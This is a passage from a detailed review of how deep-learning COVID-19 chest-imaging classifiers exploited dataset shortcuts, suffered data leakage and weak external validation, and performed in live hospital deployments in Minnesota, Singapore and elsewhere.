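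Zhang and colleagues then ran both detectors on COVIDx, the public dataset released by COVID-Net's developers. Although the detectors had learned nothing about COVID-19, the sharpness detector separated the dataset's positive and negative X-rays with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector with an AUC of 0.81. On three datasets assembled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. According to *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, more than five hundred research works used variants of COVIDx or its workflow. Zhang and colleagues tested a version from December 2022, so their figures may not hold for every earlier release.

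The same team showed the consequences by training one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, with training sets of similar size.

| AUC on | Trained on COVIDx | Trained on Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the same source | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| US multi-hospital collection | 0.57 | 0.75 |

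Anyone who chose a classifier by the first row would have chosen the wrong one. The Henry Ford result of 0.78 is also close to the AUCs of the Minnesota and Dutch X-ray systems. Since many infected people have nothing abnormal on an X-ray, an AUC near 1 is a reason to suspect that the classifier is using a shortcut.

### How weak testing hid the problem

External validation would have revealed many of these failures, but few developers did it. The 2021 systematic review covered papers and preprints on machine learning and COVID-19 chest imaging from 1 January to 3 October 2020. Its ten reviewers found 320 relevant papers among 2,212 records. They excluded 258 of the 320, mostly because the papers lacked the detail needed to reproduce the work. Of the 215 excluded deep-learning papers, 125 did not properly explain how the developers had prepared the images, so readers cannot tell whether positive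 and negative scans were processed differently.

That left 62 papers to examine closely. In 48 of them, the only test was internal validation. Thirteen reported external validation, but in one of those the test data included the training data. The reviewers rated each paper with PROBAST, a standard checklist that covers the participants, the input features, the outcome and the analysis. They judged 55 papers to be at high risk of bias in at least one area, and the other seven to have an unclear risk in at least one. They considered none of the models fit for clinical use.

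A high risk of bias means that a study's design could have distorted its results, but it doesn't show that the model fails. The reviewers also excluded several papers from leading journals for poor documentation, and some of those models may have been better than their documentation suggested. The search ended in October 2020, so it missed later, larger datasets. But because the reviewers had excluded the worst-documented papers, the remaining 62 were probably better than average for their time.

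A test set that seemed separate could still overlap with the training data, a fault known as data leakage. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, and the same X-ray could end up in several of them. Other people then merged the collections and released them under new names. The reviewers call these "Frankenstein datasets", and describe one whose makers combined several collections without realising that one of them already contained another. A developer who trains on one dataset and tests on another may therefore be using some of the same images for both. Leakage also occurs within a single collection when developers split X-rays of the same patient, or neighbouring slices of one CT scan, between training and testing.

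Suppose that 30 of 100 positive test images are copies of training images. A classifier that has memorised the copies detects all 30. If it also detects 60% of the other 70, or 42 images, its measured sensitivity is 72%, but among new patients it would be 60%. With more duplication, a classifier that is useless on new patients could still have high measured sensitivity.

The papers had other weaknesses that inflated their results. Of 32 diagnostic papers with clear image counts, 19 used fewer than 2,000 images for development. Almost none stated the threshold used to calculate sensitivity and specificity, so readers could not tell whether the developers had chosen it after seeing the test results. In some papers, the labels came from someone reading the same X-ray or CT scan that the classifier later assessed. Agreement with such labels shows that the software can imitate a person reading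 scans, but does not establish whether the patient was infected.

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) kept a second large review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, up to date in the *BMJ* for two years. The final version, from 2022, covers 731 new models or validations. Of these, 125 were diagnostic, including 75 based on medical images, and 606 were prognostic, meaning that they predict who will become infected or how ill a patient will get. The review's best-known result, that 545 were at high risk of bias, is easy to misquote because it concerns only the prognostic ones. The team stopped following diagnostic models after the third update, because laboratory tests had become widely available, and its ratings of those models are in the earlier versions.

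Among prognostic studies at low risk of bias, the C index, which is equivalent to the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome, ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 when developers reported on a new model and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations. The two groups did not contain all the same models, so the difference doesn't measure the decline exactly. But it suggests that early results were too optimistic even in the better studies, and even for software that mostly had no X-ray letters or image borders to exploit.

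### Cutting out the lungs and adding more hospitals

Lung segmentation removes the letters and image edges that a classifier might rely on. A program outlines the lungs and blanks out everything else before the image reaches the classifier. This stops the classifier from using a letter beside the shoulder, but it cannot remove differences in contrast and sharpness, which also affect the lung tissue. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers found shortcuts in X-rays reduced to the lungs alone.

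*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an instructive case. Bassi and Attux segmented the lungs before classification, and their heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists had also marked as potentially important. Their experiments nevertheless showed that bias from the source datasets remained. A classifier can apparently base its score on the right part of the picture and still use the wrong feature of it. (Whether such maps help a doctor who is checking one patient's result is a separate matter.)

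Segmentation can also fail in the sickest patients, so a classifier that relies on it could miss them. Pneumonia makes the lungs look white, like the tissue around them. Haynes and colleagues cite work in which extensive disease caused the program that outlines the lungs to fail, and then the classifier.

Haynes and colleagues tested a different remedy, changing what a network learns before it is trained on COVID-19 images. Most developers started from networks trained on everyday photographs. The team compared these with networks first trained on other chest X-rays, training both kinds on the same small dataset of 184 COVID-19 images and 5,000 negatives. To measure reliance on shortcuts, they covered the chest and checked whether the networks could still separate the two groups. The networks that started from chest X-rays depended less on the area outside the lungs, and their performance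 dropped significantly less on external data, probably because a network that already has features for lung shadows relies less on letters on the image. One of the external datasets came partly from the same public collection as the training images, and the team treats it as only weak evidence.

Adding data from more hospitals can help if every hospital contributes both infected and uninfected patients, because recognising the hospital then no longer reveals the label. But many developers added positives from some places and negatives from others, which gives the classifier more sources to memorise. Haynes and colleagues cite one comparison in which a model trained on a single source scored lower than models trained on such mixtures when each was tested on data from its own training sources, but did significantly better on data from other sources. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional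 Neural Networks* (2021) also concluded that COVID-19 classifiers had not achieved good results on unseen sources, despite the high accuracy in recent papers.

The Spanish X-rays show why matching matters. DeGrave and colleagues paired COVID-19 images from a Valencian collection with older negatives from another hospital, and their classifiers learned shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues used a larger set from the same collection, with negatives from the same group of hospitals and the same months, and they found almost no difference in sharpness or contrast with their detectors. A classifier trained on matched patients from a single health system, Henry Ford Health, still performed well at three external sources.

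Even after matching by hospital and date, infected patients may be older or sicker than the others, and staff may X-ray them in bed more often. A classifier could use these differences both at Henry Ford and in Wisconsin. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare infected and uninfected patients of similar age and severity, using the same type of X-ray.

A common way to correct for an image's source during training is to penalise the network whenever its internal features reveal which dataset the image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this cannot work with worst-case confounding. If all positives come from one dataset, removing every trace of the dataset also removes every trace of the disease.

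### Automated checks and synthetic edits

Developers could also look for shortcuts before training starts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that inspects large sets of X-rays, standardises them and picks out images for an expert to review. It evens out differences between images from different manufacturers' machines, removes text and letters, crops the borders and rejects unsuitable pictures. The team used 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries, and kept three of the five datasets for testing.

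The text-removal software removed all annotations from 88.5% of images, and another 8.9% had none to begin with. It left some or all of the text in under 3%. In about 0.5%, it mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for text and painted over part of the lungs, which could hide disease.

The quality score was much less reliable. It caught only 34% of poor images, with a specificity of 96.7%. Most of the poor images it missed had scratches or missing pixels, and when the team excluded images with those faults, sensitivity rose to 100%. One test dataset had many such images, so the result for a new collection would depend heavily on which faults its images had. Selby and colleagues say radiologists must remain part of the process.

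The team also tested whether removing text changes what a network learns. They trained networks to predict the direction of the X-ray beam, which radiographers sometimes write on the image. A network trained on the original X-rays became significantly less accurate when the team removed the writing, while networks trained on X-rays without text did well either way. This is good evidence that the tool can remove one shortcut. However, the team did not run the equivalent test for COVID-19, and cleaning individual images cannot fix a dataset in which the positive scans come from adults and the negative scans from toddlers.

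The software also showed that the information stored with an X-ray is an unreliable guide to its view. Only 56.5% of files gave the view in the description field, so a developer who used that field alone to balance the views would have had no information for the rest. Of the files that did give a view, 2.9% would have led the developer to label a side view as a frontal one.

Another approach is to edit the training images synthetically. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a program that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray according to a short text instruction. The edit should leave the patient's build, shoulder position and the letter marking left or right unchanged. The team then trained a classifier on each original X-ray together with its edited versions. The letter is the same on the healthy and diseased images in each set, so it doesn't help the classifier predict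 the label.

Adding the edited X-rays to the training data raised the AUC on internal data by 3% to 19% for six common findings, which included pneumonia and fluid in the lungs but not COVID-19. On external data, the AUC rose for five of the six, by 1% to 11%. Models trained on much larger collections of real X-rays still did better on unfamiliar data, so edited X-rays supplement real ones rather than replace them.

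Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic and found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases for those six findings. They saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, which may have made them more lenient. The program also added an enlarged heart without being asked, in 35% to 50% of images for most of the other findings and in 92% when the instruction was to add fluid in the lungs. Fluid often accompanies heart disease, so the 92% figure is medically plausible, but the enlarged hearts in the other images could teach a classifier a new false association. The trained classifier also tended to underestimate the chance of a second disease when it had found a first, because each instruction had added just one disease.

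Two papers show that this is a general problem with edited X-rays. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) gives examples in which existing methods added fluid to the lungs and also changed the patient's apparent race or age. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) notes that an edit can follow the instruction but also alter another finding or move a medical device. Both papers propose methods that confine the change to one region.

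Some differences between synthetic and real X-rays may be invisible to radiologists. RoentMod uses an image generator called RoentGen. When Zhang and colleagues ran their contrast detector on RoentGen's synthetic X-rays and real ones, the AUC was 0.05, which is as informative as 0.95 because the detector ranked the two groups almost perfectly in reverse. RoentMod starts from a real X-ray, so its images may differ less, but Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that subtle changes could affect their tests. A developer who adds synthetic positives to real negatives would risk recreating the original problem, because the classifier could learn to recognize synthetic images instead of disease.

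### Newer models and larger datasets

Since 2020, developers have moved from small COVID-19 classifiers to general models that learn from hundreds of thousands of X-rays and their written reports, but the larger scale has not stopped models from performing worse on data from other sources. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four large public datasets and tested every trained network on all four. The tests covered five findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, plus a label for normal X-rays. These are the average AUCs for one network, DenseNet161.

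| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CheXpert** (California) | **0.848** | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| **MIMIC-CXR** (Boston) | 0.501 | **0.879** | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| **ChestX-ray14** (Maryland) | 0.516 | 0.652 | **0.921** | 0.723 |
| **PadChest** (Spain) | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | **0.944** |

The bold figures on the diagonal are from internal validation. Every other figure is lower, and several are no better than guessing. Rafferty and Rajan trained a separate network to identify which dataset an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right, so the images contain plenty of information about their source.

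Shortcuts are probably not the only cause. Software had extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, sometimes turning "no pneumonia" into "pneumonia", and two radiologists who reviewed a sample disagreed with many of the labels. Results also varied unexpectedly between networks trained on the same Boston images. ResNet101 reached 0.860 on the Spanish data, while DenseNet161 reached only 0.490. An external test of one network is therefore a poor guide to how another would perform, even if both were trained on the same X-rays.

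In a hospital, these failures would mostly be false alarms. Rafferty and Rajan set each network's thresholds using its home data and kept them unchanged for outside data, as a hospital without local results would have to do. In most external tests, sensitivity was very high and specificity very low. A ResNet50 network trained in California had an average specificity of 79% on its home data and 32% on the Boston data. Per 100 patients without a given finding, that means 68 false alarms instead of 21.

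Models that learn from images and text together have a similar weakness. Cooke and colleagues used RoentMod to test two large general-purpose X-ray models, ElixrB and Ark+, by adding one disease to a normal X-ray and checking whether the scores for other diseases changed. Adding a different disease raised ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected of the four models tested, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points. These models seem partly to detect that a patient is ill and then raise the score for everything. A COVID-19 model with this weakness would also flag patients with heart failure or cancer.

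Two older classifiers in the same test differed only in their training data. The one trained on many collections showed stronger signs of shortcuts than the one trained on a single collection. Some of the rise in all four models may be an artefact, because RoentMod sometimes adds an unrequested enlarged heart or fluid, and a model is correct to report either one. This is unlikely to explain why adding fluid changed the score for a hernia.

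A collapsed lung is a clearer example, because doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. A classifier can score well by recognising the drain, but it is then detecting patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older network with an AUC of 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without. It also cites a study in which six image-and-text models all did better when a drain was visible.

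In their own experiment, Pedersen and colleagues attached small classifiers at 17 points inside the image-reading network of one of these models, MedCLIP, to see where confidence in a diagnosis arises. For collapsed lung, the AUC was 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the older network. Confidence rose sharply in the later layers, as other researchers had seen in networks deliberately trained on small, localised shortcuts. Pedersen and colleagues treat this as a sign of shortcut learning, though it is weaker evidence than a direct edit of the image would be. The final classifiers' scores were also badly overconfident.

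Errors in the data limited how firm the conclusions could be. Three of the five images inspected from the "no drain" group showed a drain. One of the public datasets contained a skull X-ray with labels for lung disease. Both datasets predate the pandemic, and researchers have used them for years, including as negative examples for COVID-19 classifiers.

None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments tested an image-and-text model on COVID-19, but they give no reason to expect that such a model would avoid the same failures. In *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19 Diagnosis* (September 2026), Caliman-Sturdza reviewed the field, including the newer transformer models, and concluded that early studies had reported high internal accuracy but that most had bias, little external validation and poor applicability in practice. Caliman-Sturdza lists confounding and differences between datasets among the main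 unsolved problems, and asks researchers to prioritize external validation and effects on patients.

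## What happened when chest-scan systems ran in hospitals

Very few developers tested their systems on patients as they arrived at hospital. Morton (2022), in *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial*, reports that a review of published imaging models found 45 that diagnosed COVID-19, none of which had been tested prospectively in real time. The Minnesota study was an early attempt at such a test.

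### Building the Minnesota system

Sun and colleagues used positive X-rays from March to June 2020, taken either in the two weeks before a patient's diagnosis or during a hospital stay for COVID-19. They added 9,592 public images, with one positive for every 16 negatives, to make the classifier less dependent on Minnesota's patients and machines. The public positives came from Spanish hospitals and an open collection on GitHub, and the negatives came from two American collections that predate the pandemic.

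The team tried to prevent shortcuts by outlining the lungs with a U-Net, a type of network that sorts each pixel of an image into categories, here lung and not lung. The U-Net was trained on three public datasets with hand-drawn lung outlines. On a frontal X-ray, however, the heart and diaphragm hide part of the lungs. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in the system's model card, *Chest Radiograph AI Diagnostic Tool for COVID-19 (M Health Fairview)*, that the outline may leave out these regions, in which case the classifier cannot use any sign of pneumonia there.

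The filter that set aside odd images had two stages. The first used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake X-rays and another learns to score how real an image looks. The scoring network assessed each X-ray twice, once as if it were positive and once as if it were negative, and the filter rejected the image if it scored below 0.1 both times. The second stage rejected any image in which the outlined lungs filled less than 10% or more than 90% of the picture. Together the stages removed about 10% of images, and people confirmed by eye that these were outliers. At that rate, a hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would have to manage about ten of those patients without a COVID-19 score from the system.

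On 10 November 2020 the system went live inside Epic, the software that holds the hospitals' patient records, and calculated its scores on a cloud service. The team ran an eight-week campaign to teach staff about the tool and its investigational status. At launch, the University of Minnesota announced that the tool would immediately show care teams a risk score, help to reduce the spread of the virus and save lives, and offered the software free to more than 450 health systems. The study, however, measured how well the scores separated infected from uninfected patients, not whether patients did better or fewer people caught the virus.

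### From 0.95 on public data to 0.70 in live use

The table lists the tests in the team's 2021 preprint.

| Test | X-rays | Infected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | A sample | Not stated | Above 0.95 |
| Minnesota hospitals, July 2020 | 7,005 | 25% | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | 10,002 | 30% | 0.76 |
| Emory University | 2,002 | 50% | 0.72 |
| Live use, first week, November 2020 | 683 | 20% | 0.70 |
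| Live use, January to March 2021 | 5,335 | 4.8% | 0.70 |

*Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in June 2022. The live result was still 0.70, but the external results that Morton quotes from this version are lower than the preprint's, at 0.72 for Indiana and 0.66 for Emory, which puts the live result between them. Morton also gives an AUC of 0.96 for the July 2020 X-rays from Minnesota, compared with 0.80 in the preprint. Morton has probably merged two separate tests, because the article describes those X-rays as a public dataset and the model card links the unrealistically high AUC to public datasets.

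The drop from above 0.95 to 0.80 is the easiest to explain. In the public data, infected and uninfected patients came from different countries and years, so the classifier could tell them apart by differences unrelated to the disease. In the July test, both groups came from the same hospitals in the same month.

The further drop to 0.70 probably has more to do with which patients the software scored. In July the team tested it on all adult X-rays, including those of patients already known to have COVID-19. Morton describes the infected patients in that test as having moderate or severe disease, and the team defined moderate disease by hospital admission. In live use, the software scored only patients with a negative swab result or no result yet. This restriction was sensible, because doctors don't need a prediction for a patient who has already tested positive, but it removed many of the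 patients who were easiest to recognise, those already several days into a serious illness.

Such a change can lower the AUC even if the software and the disease stay the same. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.90 when separating severely ill patients from uninfected ones, but 0.55 when separating mildly ill patients from the same uninfected group. The overall AUC is the average of the two, weighted by the share of infected patients in each group. If 70% are severely ill, it is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.55, or about 0.80. If only 40% are, it is 0.69. The Minnesota scores also tended to be higher for sicker patients, with a median of 0.2 for patients who later needed intensive care, 0.1 for other infected patients and 0.0 for uninfected ones. Sun and colleagues think the system might have performed better on patients with known COVID-19.

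The labels may also have lowered the live result. The team counted a patient as infected if a swab was positive within four weeks of the X-ray. Since the software skipped patients who already had a positive result, many of these swabs must have been taken after the X-ray, some perhaps weeks later. A patient who caught the virus in between would count as a missed case, even though the X-ray was taken before the infection.

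The software did not get noticeably worse over time. When the team divided the live data from January to March into four periods, the AUCs were 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, and their wide margins of error overlapped. A hospital that only watched for later deterioration would have had no warning, because the AUC was already at 0.70 in the first week. The data also end on 18 March 2021, before the Delta and Omicron variants became dominant, so this stability is little evidence of how well the system would have performed once they were.

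Performance varied between groups of patients. In live use the AUC was 0.72 for men and 0.66 for women. It was 0.65 for white patients, 0.72 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients, though only about 19 of the infected patients were Asian. Sun and colleagues suggest that patients from minority groups arrived with more severe disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray. The model did not disadvantage the minority groups they tested, but it ranked white patients and women less well, so their conclusion that it performs equitably is too broad.

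### A precision figure that does not add up

For January to March 2021, the preprint reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.45. Precision normally means PPV, but a PPV of 97%, meaning that 97% of flags were right, is almost impossible to reconcile with the other results. A recall of 0.45 means about 116 correct flags among 258 infected patients, so a PPV of 97% would allow only about four false alarms among 5,077 uninfected patients. With those results, the system would have an AUC of about 0.72 even if it ranked the unflagged patients at random, but the reported AUC was 0.696. The mismatch is larger in the last of the four periods, when a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.55 imply an AUC of at least about 0.77 on the same assumption, compared with a reported 0.74.

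The reported precision rose from 0.95 to 0.98 as prevalence fell from 7.1% to 3.5%, but precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), normally falls when a disease becomes rarer. The figures in the table may instead be negative predictive value (NPV), which normally rises as prevalence falls and would be about this size. The preprint does not explain the figures, so the system's real PPV is unknown.

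The distribution of scores gives a rough estimate of the PPV. About half of the infected patients and about a quarter of the uninfected ones scored 0.1 or more. With a threshold of 0.1, the software would have correctly flagged about 130 patients and wrongly flagged almost 1,300, a PPV of around 9%. The scores are rounded, so the true PPV could be somewhat different, but not close to 97%. Sun and colleagues also write that a high score was typically correct, but that claim has little support if it rests on the precision figures.

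### What a scan can show at each stage of illness

Sun and colleagues offer several explanations for the modest live result. The training data may have been inadequate, or researchers may not yet know how to develop and test such models properly. It may also be impossible to build a reliable COVID-19 detector from X-rays alone, because the images of infected patients vary so much. They range from normal lungs to acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure with widespread shadowing, and the shadows grow and fade during the illness.

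Even CT scans often show little in the first days of illness. In *Dominant CT Patterns and Immune Responses during the Early Infection Phases of Different SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, patients had scans about two or three days after their symptoms began. Only 55% of those with Delta or an earlier variant had lung lesions, as did 33% of those with Omicron. CT is therefore least informative during the days when patients are most likely to infect others and hospitals most need to know whom to isolate.

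Once pneumonia develops, CT typically shows hazy patches called ground-glass opacities, often near the outer edges of both lungs, and sometimes denser areas called consolidation, where fluid or inflammatory material has replaced the air. These changes give the classifier something to detect, but other lung infections can produce similar shadows. Heart failure or chronic lung disease may also cause shadows, and in a newly infected patient, an old lung disease may be the only abnormality on the image.

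Radiologists also have difficulty telling whether shadows on a chest X-ray come from COVID-19. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* examined the X-rays of 948 emergency patients who were short of breath in 2020. Radiologists identified COVID-19 as the cause of the shadows with a sensitivity of 50.6% and a specificity of 73%. A commercial program that looked for pneumonia of any kind reached an AUC of 0.92 on the same patients, measured against two radiologists' readings.

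Systematic reviews give a broader estimate of how accurate the scans themselves are. *Screening, Diagnostic and Prognostic Tests for COVID-19* summarises a meta-analysis of 34 studies and 9,339 infected patients, in which CT correctly identified 89.9% of patients with COVID-19 and wrongly identified 38% of those without it. X-rays correctly identified between 57% and 89% of infected patients, depending on the study, and wrongly identified between 11% and 89% of uninfected patients. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of thoracic imaging modalities for the detection of COVID-19* (2022), the March 2021 edition of the Cochrane review calculated a pooled sensitivity for X-rays of 80.6%, with a margin of error from 69.1% to 88.6%, but results varied so much between studies that a pooled figure is of little use to any one hospital.

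The current edition, by Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, replaced that one in May 2022. According to Cochrane's summary, CT had poor sensitivity but high specificity in people without symptoms, and about half of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. A clear scan is therefore weak evidence that someone who feels well is uninfected.

The Glasgow team's own classifier and the one that Zhang and colleagues trained on matched patients both scored above an AUC of 0.70, so although the disease limits what any classifier can do, it does not set the maximum at that score. A system's maximum score depends heavily on how ill the infected patients are, so a hospital that receives people early in their illness should expect lower scores than one that receives them late.

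Sun and colleagues propose a second model for patients with low scores, trained to distinguish mild COVID-19 from other conditions. It could help when the first model misses faint signs, but not when the lungs are clear. They also propose adding vital signs, laboratory results and doctors' notes, which is more promising because these provide evidence that the X-ray does not contain.

### How variants and vaccination changed the picture

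Most COVID-19 classifiers were trained on scans taken in 2020, and the typical scan has changed since then. *Comparative Analysis of Clinical and CT Findings* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 503 patients admitted to one Wuhan hospital during three periods.

| | Original strain, February 2020 | Delta, August 2021 | Omicron, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 245 | 90 | 168 |
| Severe disease | 27% | 10% | 4.8% |
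| Abnormal CT | 96% | 81% | 44% |
| Indeterminate appearance | 1.3% | 11% | 18% |
| Atypical appearance | 1.7% | 14% | 16% |

One passage in the paper gives 66.7% instead of 81% for abnormal scans in the Delta group. The last two rows use categories that radiologists agreed on during the first wave. An indeterminate scan could show COVID-19 or something else, and an atypical one looks more like another disease.

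A perfect CT reader that flagged every abnormal scan in these groups would have found 96% of the patients with the original strain but only 44% of those with Omicron. Better software could not raise the second figure unless normal-looking lungs had some hidden sign of infection.

The scans that did show disease also became harder to recognise. Omicron patients more often had nodules and small branching shadows, which doctors also see in other infections, and less often had disease spread throughout the lungs. *A Pictorial Essay Describing the CT Imaging Features of COVID-19 Cases throughout the Pandemic* describes atypical appearances as predominant in the Omicron waves. In Wuhan they were still a minority, with about two-thirds of the abnormal Omicron scans apparently keeping the typical appearance. Either way, a classifier trained on first-wave scans would have had few examples of the newer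 patterns to learn from.

The virus is only partly responsible for this change. The later patients in Wuhan were younger and had fewer other illnesses, and the hospital probably admitted milder cases as the pandemic went on. Vaccination mattered too. Among the Omicron patients, 36% of those with a booster dose had lung involvement, compared with 57% of those without one, and the difference remained after the team adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses. Vaccination made no significant difference to lung involvement in the Delta group, though only 22 of those patients were unvaccinated. *Clinical Characteristics of COVID-19 Patients Infected by the Omicron Variant of SARS-CoV-2* similarly found that several CT signs were less common after a booster but not after the initial vaccine course alone.

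A sensitivity measured in the spring of 2020 probably overstates a system's sensitivity for patients who arrive at a hospital now, because it was measured in an unvaccinated population with a different variant.

### Singapore's software looked for pneumonia

A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by having the software detect only what the image can show. Singapore did so at its National Centre for Infectious Diseases, where people with suspected COVID-19 had a chest X-ray as part of screening. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model Deployed at a National COVID-19 Screening Facility* (Sim, Ting and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that marked each frontal X-ray 1 for pneumonia of any cause or 0 for no pneumonia. Flagged X-rays moved to the top of the radiologists' reading list, but radiologists still reported every X-ray and made the final diagnosis.

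The team began with networks trained on ChestX-ray14, a large American collection, and trained them further on 4,277 local X-rays. Of these, 971 showed pneumonia, 506 from COVID-19 and 465 from other infections. The final system combined seven models. Two senior radiologists labeled the X-rays by reading them, so an infected patient with clear lungs counted as negative.

In live use the system processed 3,714 X-rays, of which 189 showed pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.95. At the chosen threshold it found 149 of the 189 cases (79%), missed 40 and raised 103 false alarms. Its specificity was 97% and its PPV was 59%. The team had chosen to keep false alarms low because they might influence the radiologists and waste scarce resources.

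An AUC of 0.95 was achievable for several reasons. The most important is that radiologists labelled the same images the software analysed, so every positive case had a visible sign. In Minnesota the label came from a swab, and many positive X-rays had no such sign. The Singapore patients were also easy to classify. They were mostly young men, average age 37, because the virus was spreading in dormitories for foreign workers at the time. Most had normal X-rays, and the centre did not treat people with other complaints, so old or unrelated lung diseases, which could have caused errors, were rare. Finally, the training and live X-rays came from the same hospital, so the result is good evidence that the system worked there but isn't an external validation.

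The same deployment shows that a good pneumonia detector can perform badly as a test for infection. Swabs were positive in 607 patients, but the software flagged the X-rays of only 48 of them, or 8%. If each X-ray came from a different patient, about 16% of all patients and about 19% of flagged patients were infected, so a flag only slightly raised the probability that someone had the virus. Sim and colleagues attribute the low number of infected patients flagged to Singapore's extensive testing and contact tracing, which brought in many people with few or no symptoms.

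The software's mistakes did limited harm because it only changed the order of the queue. A false alarm moved an X-ray forward unnecessarily, while an X-ray with a missed pneumonia kept its normal place and a radiologist still read it. If the centre had used a result of 0 to send people home without a reading, no radiologist would have checked the 40 missed cases.

The benefit was also modest. Average reporting time fell 22%, from nine minutes in the three weeks before deployment to seven minutes in the three weeks after, at a hospital that already aimed to report every X-ray within an hour. There was no comparison group, so a quieter period or a change in staffing could have contributed. Reordering a queue also does not normally shorten the average wait, because each X-ray that moves forward delays the ones it passes. If the software caused the improvement, radiologists must have reported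 faster for some other reason, such as knowing its result before they started. The waiting time for patients with pneumonia would have been a more relevant measure. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few positive cases to establish the system's full value.

### Accuracy still varied by hospital in 2026

Looking for general lung findings makes the task easier, but accuracy can still vary between hospitals. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. The product carries the European CE mark for medical devices, and its manufacturer trained it on more than 300,000 X-rays. It checks for seven findings, including fractures, collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, but not COVID-19. The closest is "consolidation/opacity", the kind of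 shadow that pneumonia produces.

The team used X-rays from 940 adults who had also had a CT scan between June and December 2024. For consolidation, the two examinations had to be within two days of each other. Radiologists who didn't know the software's answer first looked for each finding on the CT scan, then decided whether it was visible on the X-ray. Only visible findings counted as positive. This is a fair way to test software that reads X-rays, but the reported sensitivity does not account for pneumonia that only CT can reveal.

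| Consolidation/opacity | All four hospitals | Range between hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the finding | 18% | 5% to 28% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 43% to 86% |
| Specificity | 82% | 73% to 92% |
| PPV | 49% | 7% to 72% |

Across the four hospitals, about half of the flags for consolidation were false, or 15 false flags for every 100 X-rays. The lowest sensitivity, specificity and PPV all appear from the totals to have come from one hospital in Istanbul, where only 14 of 299 patients had consolidation. The software found six of them and raised almost 80 false alarms, more than half of the total from all four hospitals.

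With only 14 cases, the low sensitivity in Istanbul could be due to chance. The differences between hospitals were statistically significant for specificity and PPV but not for sensitivity. The low prevalence in Istanbul explains part of the low PPV but not the low specificity. Basar and colleagues list differences in patients, X-ray machines, image processing and the use of portable equipment as possible causes of the low specificity, but their study could not separate the effects of each.

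All four hospitals used the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50. The team had only yes-or-no results, not the underlying scores, so it could not calculate an AUC, check calibration or test whether a different threshold would have suited Istanbul better. A hospital that gets only yes-or-no results from the product could not do this either. All the patients had also needed a CT scan, so they were probably sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray, and the PPV could be lower still among ordinary patients. Basar and colleagues recommend that hospitals test the software on their own patients first, keep monitoring it and use it under a radiologist's supervision.

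### What imaging tools are for in 2026

It is unclear whether any hospital still uses a dedicated COVID-19 detector in routine care. According to the Minnesota system's public model card from January 2026, the model is not publicly available, but researchers can request it for investigation. The card recommends the tool only as an addition to clinical judgement and confirmatory testing. Its description of the tool's purpose is confusing because it lists diagnosis as both an intended use and an excluded one.

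Recent tests of commercial products, including hChestXR and ChestEye, concern broader tasks than detecting COVID-19. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities in Chest Radiographs* assessed ChestEye on X-rays from June to August 2024, using nine categories that included consolidation and tuberculosis but not COVID-19. Such products can still draw attention to a patient with COVID-19 pneumonia, but they report a shadow in the lung, and doctors and laboratory tests have to determine its cause.

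Software can also measure how much of the lung is affected in patients who already have a diagnosis. Han and colleagues used a commercial CT program to calculate the volume of diseased lung in their Wuhan patients, and two radiologists corrected its outlines in every case. The software did not have to identify the virus that caused the damage, because a swab test had already done so.

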